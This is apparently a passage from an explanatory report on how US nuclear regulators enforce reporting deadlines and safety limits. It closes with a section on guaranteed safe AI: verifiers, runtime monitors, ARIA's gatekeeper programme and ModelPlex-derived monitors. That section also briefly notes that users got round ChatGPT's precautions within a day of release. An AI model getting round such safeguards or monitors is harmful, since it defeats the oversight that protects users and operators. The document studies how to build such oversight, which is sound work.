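| Emergency departure from a specification under section 50.54(x) | 1 hour | 60 days |
| Start of a shutdown that the specifications require | 4 hours | 60 days, if the plant completes the shutdown |
| Unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades safety | 8 hours | 60 days |
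| Operation prohibited by the technical specifications | None for this reason alone | 60 days |

Operators still record events they don't report, because the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to keep whatever records the specifications call for. NRC inspectors at the plant can read these records, but other operators and the public normally can't.

Exceeding a safety limit has the most serious consequences. The operator must shut down the reactor, find the cause, explain why the corrective action should prevent a repeat, and file a licensee event report. Only the Commission can then authorize a restart, whereas after an ordinary shutdown for a broken diesel generator, the operator can restart once the repair is done. The requirement for Commission approval applies automatically only when a safety limit is exceeded. At Davis-Besse, pressure and fuel temperature stayed within their safety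 limits despite the hole in the reactor head, so the NRC had to impose its restart condition separately.

### Operation prohibited by the specifications

An operator that finds an LCO unmet and completes the required actions on time has complied with the specifications. In the earlier example of a failed diesel generator, a repair at hour 70 needs no report. If the crew starts shutting down after hour 72 and finishes the repair at hour 75, the operator must telephone the NRC within four hours of starting the shutdown. It does not have to file a written report, because the plant never completed the shutdown. If the reactor is still running after hour 78 with the diesel broken, the specifications prohibit its operation and the operator must file a report.

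Operators discover many violations only afterwards. For example, the mechanic who finds the cracked fuel line may be able to show from its condition that it broke three weeks earlier. The operator may still meet the 72-hour repair deadline, because that period starts at discovery. But the operator must report that the plant ran for three weeks without a diesel generator it was required to have.

Without firm evidence of an earlier failure, the NRC's reporting guidelines, NUREG-1022, let the operator assume that a fault found in a routine test began when the test revealed it. For idle equipment this is usually wrong. If hidden faults arise at a constant rate and tests are 730 hours apart, the chance that a fault is more than 72 hours old when a test finds it is

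1 − 72/730 ≈ 90 percent.

Some faults begin with the test itself, for instance when a motor burns out on starting, which lowers the figure. The assumption is still practical, because staff can seldom tell when a hidden fault began and would otherwise have to report a violation after nearly every failed test. But it makes the number of reported violations depend partly on how hard operators try to find out when a fault began, so a plant that investigates thoroughly can look worse than one that doesn't.

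The rule also exempts a late surveillance test from reporting if the equipment passes. The scheduling mistake breaks the specification, but the test confirms the assumption it was meant to check.

### Unanalyzed conditions

An operator can comply with every LCO while the plant is in a state that the safety analysis never considered. Suppose an engineer finds that a fire barrier between the cables of two safety trains was never installed. One fire could then disable both trains. Many plants have moved their fire barrier requirements out of the technical specifications, so there may be no LCO to violate, but the operator must still tell the NRC within eight hours if the condition significantly degrades safety. The reporting rules therefore reach some of the assumptions that have no binding limit of their own. (Errors in the analysis itself have a separate reporting rule.)

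Deciding whether an event belongs in this category takes more judgement than deciding whether a plant has overrun a deadline, which only requires checking the time. One commenter on a proposal to change the telephone rule complained that words such as "seriously", "significantly" and "could" led to strenuous debates within plants or with the NRC. The complaint is fair, but a more precise definition would have to describe in advance conditions that nobody had analysed.

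### A warning that did not reach Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse on top of the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the coolant circuit. As steam escaped, the water level in the pressurizer rose even though the circuit as a whole was losing water. Operators took the high level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water and stopped the emergency injection. After about 20 minutes they worked out what had happened and closed another valve to block the leak. The reactor had been at only about 9 percent power, so it had little decay heat, and the fuel survived.

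On 28 March 1979, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock and Wilcox plant. The operators again saw a high level and cut back the injection. This reactor had been running near full power. More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak, and about half the core melted.

The NRC and Babcock and Wilcox had both known about the 1977 event. In February 1978, an engineer at the company warned colleagues that operators might again stop the injection too early, and urged the company to send clearer instructions, but it sent none before the accident. Utilities already had to report events in the 1970s, so the missing step was recognising what this event implied for other plants and telling their operators in time.

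After the accident, the NRC set up an office to analyse operating experience, and in 1980 it introduced the telephone rule. The present system of licensee event reports took effect in 1984.

### From a report to an inspection

Operators phone their notices to the NRC's Headquarters Operations Center, which is staffed around the clock. According to the NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), the duty officer then enters the event in a database and a morning email. If the event seems to need faster attention, as a complicated reactor trip might, the officer also phones the staff concerned, typically within an hour of the notice. Staff may then check whether the event meets the criteria for sending a special team of inspectors.

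The deadlines reflect how soon the NRC might need to act. When it adopted the present version in 2000, the Commission chose four hours for unplanned disturbances that might lead it to partly activate its response plan, and for events likely to alarm the public. It chose eight hours for events that might call for action within about a day, such as a special inspection.

The operator of Pilgrim, a plant in Massachusetts, made two reports in one day in January 2015. It made the first after a winter storm cut off the plant's grid supply and the reactor tripped. It made the second about ten hours later, because the plant's response had run into complications and some of the systems for dealing with the event had failed. The NRC put its incident response centre into monitoring mode, although the plant had not met the criteria for an emergency. When both reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland tripped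 later that year, the NRC took about 24 hours to decide on a special inspection.

Such inspections have become less common. The NRC carried out 140 from 2006 to 2018. The average fell from about 14 a year in the first seven years to about 7 in the last six, and there were 4 in 2018. Plants may have had fewer serious events, or the agency may have become less inclined to send a team, but the totals don't show which.

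The written reports are more useful than the telephone notices for learning about causes. Industry commenters told the NRC that they rely on the written reports, along with inspection reports and a database run by the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. They found the telephone notices too brief to support corrective action at other plants.

### Precursors to an accident

The NRC's accident sequence precursor programme, which started in 1979, uses event reports to estimate how close plants have come to core damage. For an event such as a loss of grid power, analysts calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged, given what had already happened and which equipment was broken. For a fault that existed without such an event, they calculate the added risk over its duration, using the same formula as for completion times. Either counts as a precursor if the result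 is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

Take the earlier illustration, in which a missing diesel raises the frequency of core damage from 1 to 6 in 100,000 a year. An outage of three days adds about 0.4 in a million, below the threshold. If an investigation shows that the diesel had been broken for 30 days, the result is

0.00005 × 30/365 ≈ 4 in a million,

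which makes it a precursor. So the date at which the fault began, which determines whether the operator has to report a violation, also determines how serious the event looks in the risk figures.

The calculation helps separate serious departures from trivial ones, which a count of violations can't do. Analysts put the corroded head at Davis-Besse at about 6 in 1,000, well into the significant range. However, they can only assess events that somebody has noticed. In 2001, when most of that steel was already gone, the reports from Davis-Besse contained nothing they could put into the model.

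### The dispute over prompt notice

In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to stop requiring telephone notices of non-emergency events. NEI argued that plants already told the NRC's resident inspectors about these events, that the calls distracted staff from dealing with them, and that the written reports would inform the public well enough. The NRC received 16 comments, of which 11 came from NEI and reactor operators, all supporting the petition, and two opposed it.

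Notifying the NRC of an event by telephone takes an estimated half hour. PRIA's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* (2026), a regulation-tracking service's summary of an NRC notice, gives an estimate of about 563 calls a year from licensees of all kinds, taking 281.5 hours in total. Deciding whether an event requires a call can take much longer, and one commenter estimated that each licensee evaluates 30 to 40 events a year that turn out not to need one.

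The NRC agreed in 2021 to review the requirements one by one but rejected most of NEI's case. Telling the resident inspector is voluntary, and inspectors are not always available. If a safety system operated on a Friday night, the agency might not hear of it until Monday. The operations centre also records its calls, but nobody would record a conversation with an inspector.

NEI had also claimed that in almost 40 years the NRC had never acted to protect the public within hours of a nonemergency notice. The NRC responded by citing events at Pilgrim and Calvert Cliffs. Those cases show that it uses the notices, but monitoring a plant and sending inspectors the next day are not the protective action NEI meant. The NRC's better argument is that it cannot know beforehand which event will get worse. Pilgrim's first notice reported that the plant had lost its grid supply and tripped, and the complications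 came later.

Clearer guidance can reduce the reporting burden without removing the requirement to report. Operators once sent hundreds of notices a year about major losses of emergency communications or assessment capability. In 2014, the NRC endorsed industry guidance on what counts as a major loss, after which the number fell to between 50 and 60 a year.

### Six notices to drop

By 2024 the NRC's staff had moved much closer to NEI's position. Furstenau (2024), in *Proposed Rule*, asked the Commission to approve a draft that would end six of the telephone notices. Furstenau was then the agency's acting executive director for operations. Three of the six have no counterpart in the rule on written reports:

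| Notice the 2024 draft would end | Present deadline | Written report still due? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling water enters the coolant system, or should have, on a valid signal | 4 hours | Yes |
| News release or notice to another government agency | 4 hours | No |
| Valid operation of specified safety systems | 8 hours | Yes |
| Condition that could have prevented a safety function | 8 hours | Yes |
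| Transport of a radioactively contaminated person to an outside hospital | 8 hours | No |
| Major loss of emergency communications, response or assessment capability | 8 hours | No |

Under the draft, operators would still have had to give prompt notice of unanalyzed conditions, seriously degraded barriers, shutdowns required by the specifications, emergency departures from them, and trips of a running reactor. They could have given some of these notices through an online portal instead of by telephone. The draft kept most of the notices that were tied directly to technical specifications, but operators would no longer have had to call about a fault just because it could have disabled a safety function. The NRC might therefore have learned later about system failures like those in Pilgrim's second notice.

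Furstenau acknowledged that headquarters and the public would hear of some events later, but considered routine inspections and written reports sufficient. One staff member formally refused to concur, arguing that the change reduced openness, did not account for new reactor designs and would shift work to resident inspectors, which the Commission had forbidden. Another suggested keeping three of the notices but allowing operators more than eight hours to give them.

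The staff estimated a combined net benefit to the agency and industry of $3.7 million over the life of the rule, using a 7 percent discount rate. Even if the industry received all of it, that would be only around $40,000 for each operating US reactor. The staff also counted efficiency gains they did not quantify, so the case for the draft depended largely on whether the notices were useful enough to justify the attention they took.

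### The proposal of September 2026

The NRC took up nonemergency reporting again in a much larger package, docket NRC-2025-1138. The package went to the White House for review on 17 July 2026, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *OIRA Tracker Fact Sheet* (2026). The agency announced it on 11 September. The package carries out part of an executive order, which Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes as directing the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power.

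gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, lists ten changes from the NRC's announcement. One would "update requirements for reporting nonemergency events at nuclear power plants", another would clarify and update the reporting of defects and noncompliance, and a third would reduce routine reporting and record-keeping. The package also covers earthquake design, control-room staffing and decommissioning. The 2024 draft shows which notices the staff had already been willing to give up, but the Commission is not bound to choose the same six.

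Comments on the proposed rule were due by 9 November 2026, according to PRIA's *Nine Nuclear 'Abnormal Occurrences' Detailed in 2025 Report*. On 13 November Targeted News Service carried a letter in which the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an antinuclear group, urged the NRC to withdraw or revise a "Reactor Licensing and Oversight Rule", apparently this one. NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), a schedule from February, listed the final rule for 23 November, but it also listed the proposal for May. Until a final rule takes effect, operators must still meet the existing deadlines of one, four and eight hours.

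## What happens when the plant, the world or the analysis changes?

Event reports mostly concern departures from limits that everyone takes to be right. But a limit can also stop matching the plant it protects if the operator alters the plant or the sea warms, or an engineer may find a mistake in the calculation behind the limit.

### Changing the plant without asking

Operators replace pumps, reroute cables and rewrite procedures throughout a plant's life, and the NRC could not review every alteration. Section 50.59 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, separates the changes that need approval from those that don't. An operator may alter equipment or procedures that the safety analysis report describes, as long as this requires no change to the technical specifications and the answer to all of these eight questions is no:

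- Would an accident in the report become more than minimally more frequent?
- Would equipment important to safety become more than minimally more likely to malfunction?
- Would the consequences of an accident in the report increase more than minimally?
- Would the consequences of an equipment malfunction increase more than minimally?
- Could a type of accident occur that the report does not cover?
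- Could equipment malfunction with a result that the report does not cover?
- Would the plant exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against radioactive release?
- Would the operator depart from the report's method of calculating accidents?

These procedures include the response times that the analysis assumes for the crew. An operator that wants to give its crew 20 minutes for a step instead of 10 therefore has to answer the same questions as it would for a new pump.

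The eighth question prevents a change of method from hiding a reduction in safety. Suppose a slower pump raises the calculated cladding temperature by 60 °F, and the operator switches to a newer computer program that calculates temperatures 100 °F lower for any plant. The reported temperature would fall by 40 °F even though the plant had become less safe. An operator therefore has to use the same method to calculate results before and after a plant change. It may adjust that method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, but it can switch to a different one only if the NRC has approved it for that use.

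The operator answers the questions itself and must write down its reasoning. It must also send the NRC a brief summary of its changes at least once every 24 months, so the agency may first hear of a modification two years after the operator made it.

If any answer is yes, the operator needs a licence amendment, which the NRC must approve. Under eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the operator submits its analysis, and the agency normally publishes a notice so that the public can comment and request a hearing. The NRC can issue the amendment before any hearing if it finds "no significant hazards consideration", meaning that the change would not significantly increase the probability or consequences of an analysed accident, make a new kind of accident possible or significantly reduce a safety margin. If waiting would force a plant to shut down, the agency can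 also skip the advance notice, unless the operator created the emergency by applying too late.

### The fuel pool at Millstone Unit 1

Section 50.59 works only if the operator notices that it is making a change. At Unit 1 of the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the safety analysis of the storage pool treated moving about a third of the reactor's fuel into the pool as the normal case, which is roughly the share that a refuelling replaces. For years, the staff routinely moved the entire core into the pool at ordinary refuellings, and sometimes started sooner after shutdown than the analysis assumed.

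Both departures put more heat into the pool. A standard approximation for the decay heat *P* of a reactor that ran at power *P*₀ for *T* seconds and stopped *t* seconds ago is

*P*/*P*₀ ≈ 0.062 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)].

For example, if a reactor produced 2,000 megawatts of heat for 18 months, its core would give off about 4.5 megawatts ten days after shutdown, and a third of the core about 1.5. Three days after shutdown, the whole core would give off nearly 7 megawatts, more than four times as much as the third would at ten days. The pool's cooling equipment can probably remove that heat while all of it works. If some of the equipment fails, the water heats up faster than it would with the smaller load, and the staff have less time to restore cooling.

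George Galatis, an engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, objected to the practice and took his case to the NRC in 1995. In March 1996 *Time* magazine put him on its cover. By the end of that month all three Millstone reactors were shut, and none could restart without the approval of the NRC's commissioners. Units 2 and 3 eventually returned to service, but Unit 1 never did. In October 1996 the NRC asked operators across the country to explain how they knew their plants still matched their design documents.

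Practice had also drifted at plants other than Millstone. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, told the commissioners that in some areas industry practice under the rule differed from what NRC staff expected.

### How small is "minimal"?

Part of the trouble was the rule's wording. Before 1999, an operator had to ask whether the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased" (Federal Register, 1998). Read literally, that wording required operators to take almost any conceivable increase to the NRC. The final rule replaced that question with the present ones about a "more than minimal" increase (Federal Register, 1999).

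For consequences, the NRC staff proposed that an operator could treat an increase in the calculated radiation dose as minimal if it used no more than 10 percent of the gap between the existing dose and the regulatory limit. The resulting dose also had to stay within the guideline value in the NRC's review plan, which is often lower than the regulatory limit.

The 10 percent allowance applies to whatever gap remains, so an operator can use it repeatedly. If the original gap is *M*, then after *n* changes that each use the full allowance, the remaining gap is

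*M* × 0.9ⁿ.

Seven such changes use up just over half of the margin, unless the dose reaches the review plan's ceiling first. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in comments published by the NRC, found the 10 percent figure insufficiently justified, even though the staff and the industry agreed on it. The committee also wanted a clearer account of how the agency would manage incremental changes. The request was reasonable because the eight questions compare each change with the plant as the operator has already changed it.

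### The proposal of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed giving operators more flexibility under section 50.59. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (docket NRC-2025-0975) would let them use probabilistic risk assessment to answer the section's questions about accident frequency and equipment malfunctions. Operators could show that a change has only a small effect on the frequency of core damage and the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material. The risk model would have to cover the change and have supported an earlier application that the NRC approved. The plant would also have to keep adequate safety margins and several layers of defence.

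The risk figures measure something different from the present question. Suppose a modification doubles the frequency of an accident from 1 to 2 in 10,000 a year, and other systems prevent core damage in all but one of every 10,000 such accidents. The core damage frequency then rises by

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001,

or 1 in 100 million a year. It is hard to call a doubling minimal, but easy to say that of the increase in core damage frequency. The proposal has logic on its side, since core damage is what endangers the public. But the small result depends on the other systems staying as reliable as the model assumes, and an operator may be altering those as well.

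The second proposed change would let an operator adopt new calculation methods without NRC review of each one, if the NRC had approved the operator's programme for "verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification" for that kind of calculation. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, validation compares its results with experiments, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the results could be. The proposal cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which issued guidance on the credibility of computer models in 2023 and approves some changes to medical AI in advance.

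The present rule discourages better tools, because an operator may have to pay for an amendment to use a more accurate program. However, old methods are often inaccurate on purpose. A realistic calculation of a pipe break leaves out the conservative method's extra decay heat, so it gives a lower cladding temperature even though the plant hasn't changed. The operator can then use the difference to justify, say, slower pumps. In 1999 the Commission said it wanted to allow "only a small degree of flexibility" where a new method produced less conservative results. The 2026 proposal acknowledges that approved programmes would shift attention away from the "inherent conservatisms" of particular methods.

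NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in the agency's announcement that the whole package, which covers far more than section 50.59, "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (NRC (2026)). Some conservatism is surely unnecessary, but identifying which parts requires the kind of review of individual methods that the proposal would reduce.

Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gives 31 August as the deadline for comments. The executive order behind the package set a 23 November deadline for finishing the new rules, and in March the NRC said it was on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By July, Nieh expected the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported. gHale's *Rule to Streamline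 Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) reports that the first major change to reactor regulations the NRC completed under the order was a different rule, on the use of data from government reactor projects. The NRC had apparently not issued the final section 50.59 changes by early December 2026, so operators still have to use the existing questions.

### Seawater at 75 °F

Millstone Unit 2 uses seawater from Niantic Bay, on Long Island Sound, to cool safety equipment, including the emergency diesel generators. Its designers assumed that the water would be no warmer than 75 °F, and the licence set the same limit. When the unit started up in 1975, the sea seemed unlikely to get that warm. Scientists have seen the water warm by about 2.8 °F since then, CT Mirror reported.

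In the summer of 2012 the Sound averaged 1.7 °F above normal. If the water exceeded the temperature limit, the licence required the owner, Dominion, to shut down the reactor rather than reduce power, as another CT Mirror article explained. Dominion had been using the highest of the temperature readings from three locations and asked to use their average instead. The NRC granted this in an emergency amendment, *Millstone Power Station Unit 2* (2012). Emails between NRC staff describe what happened the following weekend (Ambrosini, 2012, *Millstone Unit 2 UHS*; Bellamy, 2012, *Millstone Unit 2 TS Required Shutdown*).

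| Date in 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 July | Dominion applies to average the readings |
| 9 August | Dominion asks for emergency treatment, expecting to pass the limit at about 5 p.m. the next day |
| 10 August | The NRC issues the amendment |
| 11 August, 9:30 p.m. | The average passes 74.9 °F, the highest reading that still ensures 75 °F |
| 12 August, 8:30 a.m. | After a brief improvement, the water passes the limit again |
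| 12 August, 1:46 p.m. | Unit 2 reaches hot standby, within the six hours allowed |
| 25 August | Unit 2 returns to full output |

By 27 August the bay had cooled to about 72 °F, according to The Day's *Millstone's Unit 2 back in operation* (2012).

Averaging the readings removed some pessimism from the measurement. Even if three thermometers sit in identical water, the highest reading is usually too high, because at least one of them usually errs upwards. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, the highest reading exceeds the true temperature by about 0.85*σ* on average. The mean of the three has no such bias, and its standard deviation is *σ*/√3. But the readings may also differ because the water is warmer at one location, and equipment that draws from there would then receive water warmer than the average.

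The plant needed a higher limit to avoid another shutdown. About 20 months after the shutdown, the NRC raised the limit to 80 °F. The Day's *Millstone 2 may now use warmer cooling water* called this the first such increase for any of the 13 US nuclear plants on marine waters, although plants on rivers and lakes had received increases before.

To justify an increase like this, engineers have to show that the equipment can still shed its heat into warmer water. The heat that a heat exchanger transfers is roughly

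*Q* = *UA* × Δ*T*,

where *A* is its surface area, *U* measures how easily heat crosses that surface, and Δ*T* is the average temperature difference between the two sides. Suppose, for illustration, that the hot side averages 125 °F and the seawater 75 °F, so that Δ*T* is 50 °F. With seawater at 80 °F it falls to 45 °F, and the same exchanger transfers 10 percent less heat.

Engineers have several ways to make up the difference. They can let the hot side rise to 130 °F, which brings the equipment five degrees closer to the temperature at which it fails. They can show that more water flows through the exchanger than the old analysis assumed, or that less dirt coats its tubes, which raises *U*. But if the new analysis assumes cleaner tubes, staff must keep them clean and inspect them often enough to confirm that they are. The higher seawater temperature limit then depends on a stricter assumption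 about the plant, which may need its own limit or test.

The water reached 77 °F at one point in 2012, three degrees below the new limit. At the average rate of warming since 1975, it would take about 40 years to warm by another three degrees, but a single hot summer could push it to the limit much sooner.

### A limit that is itself wrong

The operator of Millstone Unit 2 knew that an assumption was about to fail because it was measuring the water. Operators get no such warning of a mistake in the safety analysis. In the earlier pressure-limit example, technicians set the reactor trip at 2,385 psig, 25 psi below the value in the analysis, to allow for errors. Suppose an engineer later finds that the calculation left out a delay in the electronics. With the delay included, the reactor must trip by 2,370 psig to keep the pressure below the safety limit. With the same 25 psi allowance, the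 setting should be no higher than 2,345 psig.

The limit in the licence is still 2,385. A technician who finds the instrument set to that value records a pass, and the operator complies fully even though the plant lacks the protection the specification is meant to provide. Engineers call such a specification nonconservative. Surveillance tests cannot reveal the problem because they compare the plant with the incorrect limit.

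The NRC addressed these cases in December 1998 in Administrative Letter 98-10. An operator that discovers an inadequate specification should treat it much as it would defective equipment. The operator should evaluate whether the affected systems can still do their job and impose a stricter limit of its own, in this case 2,345 psig. The NRC accepts this limit as a short-term measure, but expects the operator to apply for an amendment in good time to correct the licence.

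This arrangement protects the plant sooner than an amendment could, since an operator can issue a new instruction the same day. But "in good time" sets no deadline for the amendment. Until it arrives, the number in the licence is unsafe, and the safe number in the operator's instruction has no more legal force than the requirements that operators moved out of the technical specifications.

### Reporting errors in the calculation

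The Code of Federal Regulations also requires operators to report errors in the emergency cooling analysis itself. Under Section 50.46, which contains the 2,200 °F limit on cladding temperature, operators must report at least once a year on every change or error that affects the calculated temperature. If a change or error is significant, meaning that the temperature differs by more than 50 °F from the last acceptable calculation, the operator must report it within 30 days and include a schedule for a new analysis or other action.

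The operator must add up the sizes of successive corrections, ignoring whether each one raises or lowers the calculated temperature. If one correction raises it by 30 °F and another lowers it by 25 °F, the net change is 5 °F, but the sum under the rule is 55 °F, so the operator must report within 30 days. This makes sense because two large errors that happen to cancel are still evidence that the model is unreliable.

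The 50 °F threshold is thus a measure of trust in the calculation, whereas the plant's safety depends on the distance to 2,200 °F:

| Calculated temperature before | Error found | Corrected temperature | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 °F | +40 °F | 1,740 °F | Annual report |
| 1,700 °F | +120 °F | 1,820 °F | Report within 30 days |
| 2,180 °F | +30 °F | 2,210 °F | Immediate steps to restore compliance, and an event report |

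The error in the last row is the smallest of the three, but it is the only one that takes the plant past the limit.

The NRC's July 2026 package includes an optional replacement for these rules, section 50.46a. Operators that chose it would have 60 days to report a significant error. For conventional fuel, the 50 °F threshold would still apply to pipe breaks up to a certain size, and a second threshold would cover oxidation of the cladding. For larger and rarer breaks, an error would count as significant only if it significantly reduced the plant's ability to meet the cooling requirements. This looser test would leave more to the operator's judgement.

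### Relaxing a limit that binds

As the seawater approached the limit, Dominion asked the NRC to let it measure the water differently, and the NRC agreed on the day the company expected to exceed the limit. At Davis-Besse, the operator obtained a looser specification for the radiation monitors while a leak was probably clogging their filters. A sceptic could conclude that the NRC enforces limits only until complying with them becomes expensive.

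The usual defense of relaxing a limit is that the operator has to justify each change with a new analysis. Millstone Unit 2 largely supports this. The emergency amendment gave the plant a little more room under the limit by changing how staff measured the water temperature, and when the average passed 74.9 °F the reactor shut down for nearly two weeks. The limit rose by five degrees only after a long review. But a new analysis protects the plant only if it addresses why the limit became hard to meet, and the relaxation at Davis-Besse left the cause of the fouling unexplained.

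New analyses can also be biased as a group even if each study is honest. Operators usually commission a study because a limit is costing them money, and they apply for an amendment if the result helps. Suppose the highest safe water temperature at several similar plants is really 80 °F, and each plant's study could be off by a few degrees either way. An operator whose study gives 83 °F will request a higher limit than one whose study gives 78 °F, and one whose study gives 74 °F won't apply. The limits that change will therefore tend to be those where the error favoured the operator. NRC review and pessimistic assumptions counteract this bias, which is a reason to be careful about removing both at once.

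Limits can also tighten, as when an operator corrects a nonconservative specification. But operators have less reason to look for limits that are too loose, because these don't interfere with daily operation. The duty to report calculation errors helps only after someone has found them.

Many small relaxations could each be harmless and still add up to a serious loss of margin. The proposed section 50.46a would partly guard against this. An operator seeking approval for a change under that section would have to estimate the combined effect on risk of that change and all its earlier changes under the section. For changes that had a minimal effect on risk and needed no approval, the operator would only have to send the NRC a short description every 24 months. An operator that made only such changes might therefore never have to show the NRC their combined effect.

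## Can the assumptions behind an AI safety guarantee be measured in use?

The NRC can limit coolant pressure because every plant has gauges that measure it. Holding an AI system to the assumptions of its formal guarantee would also require measuring them while the system runs. Some of those assumptions are about concrete quantities, such as a tyre's grip on the road, and others are about what the word "harm" means.

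### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general design for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. It has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

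A reactor's safety analysis has similar parts. The program that simulates water and steam is a world model, and the 2,200 °F limit on cladding temperature is part of the specification. But a reactor analyst simulates selected accidents, while a full proof covers every input the world model allows.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and they consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. They distrust testing partly because OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of release.

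Even a level 10 proof holds only within the world model. Suppose the model has a chance of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step. A proof that covers *n* steps then holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If a system takes ten steps a second and *ε* is one in a million, this comes to 96 percent for an hour but only 42 percent for a day. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it must shut down or move to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This resembles a surveillance interval. But the new verification has to include new evidence about the world, since repeating the old proof on the old model would produce the same result.

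They also recommend a runtime monitor (software that checks during operation whether the assumptions still hold) and a trustworthy backup system to take over when they don't.

### What ARIA has funded

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In April 2025, the University of Oxford reported that nine UK teams would develop methods for providing such guarantees (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

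The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had abandoned an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning because general models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then dropped a second funding round for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and shifted its main focus to cybersecurity. Existing projects could finish. In the programme's revised plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Ammann now directs the programme, which is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

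AI has made proofs about software much less work to produce. Ammann's 2026 letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general AI models produced verified code for 82 percent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

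In the benchmark, the models started from existing specifications. The results therefore measure how well AI can satisfy a specification, but not whether the specification is right or whether its assumptions hold on a real computer. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on these two questions as proofs become easier to produce. In its latest call for proposals, ARIA asks for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will attack each verified system. If an attack succeeds even though the proof is correct, the attackers have found a false assumption or a gap in the specification.

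### A car that can stop in time

In the earlier braking example, a car with speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *b* can stop within a gap *d* if

*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *d*.

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the car travels 10 metres before the brakes act and 33.3 metres while braking. The total of 43.3 metres fits within a 50-metre gap. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², the total rises to 60 metres. The proof no longer applies, and the car hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second.

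To find out how far *b* can fall before the guarantee fails, rearrange the inequality:

*b* ≥ *v*²/(2(*d* − *vt*)) = 400/80 = 5 m/s².

The car's instruments can measure its speed and the gap, and its computer can time its own reactions. Braking power is harder to measure, because a car can cruise for hours on a slippery road with no sign of how poorly it would stop. Even gentle braking at 2 m/s² doesn't help, since it works equally well whether the car's maximum is 4 or 6 m/s². An emergency pump presents the same problem because it stands idle until an accident.

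Engineers could estimate grip from rain sensors or from small differences in wheel speed, or test it directly by braking hard. A direct test gives better evidence but disturbs the passengers and the traffic behind. Either way, they have to allow for measurement error, as nuclear engineers do when they set a reactor's trip setpoint. If the estimate can be 1 m/s² too high, it must be at least 6 m/s² to ensure that the true value is at least 5 m/s².

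### Deriving a monitor from the proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for deriving a monitor from the verified model, with a proof that the monitor is correct. An engineer who chose what to monitor by intuition might overlook a condition that the safety proof needs.

Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds at most *m* litres and now contains *x*. A controller chooses the flow *f*, in litres per second, at least once every *ε* seconds (here *ε* is a length of time). The model lets it choose any flow in the range

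−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*ε*,

so the tank can't overfill before the next decision. The engineer first proves that every possible run of this model keeps the water between 0 and *m*. The software then considers a single step of the real system and asks whether any run of the model could lead from the values before the step to the values after it. By applying rules of logic, it reduces that question to a formula that contains only arithmetic. If the real values satisfy the formula, the proof covers the step.

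Suppose the tank can hold 10 litres and contains 9.8, and the controller sets the flow every half second. There is room for 0.2 litres, so the flow can be at most 0.4 litres per second. If the controller requests 1 litre per second, the monitor blocks it. This check doesn't depend on how the controller chose the flow, so it also works for a neural network that nobody can interpret.

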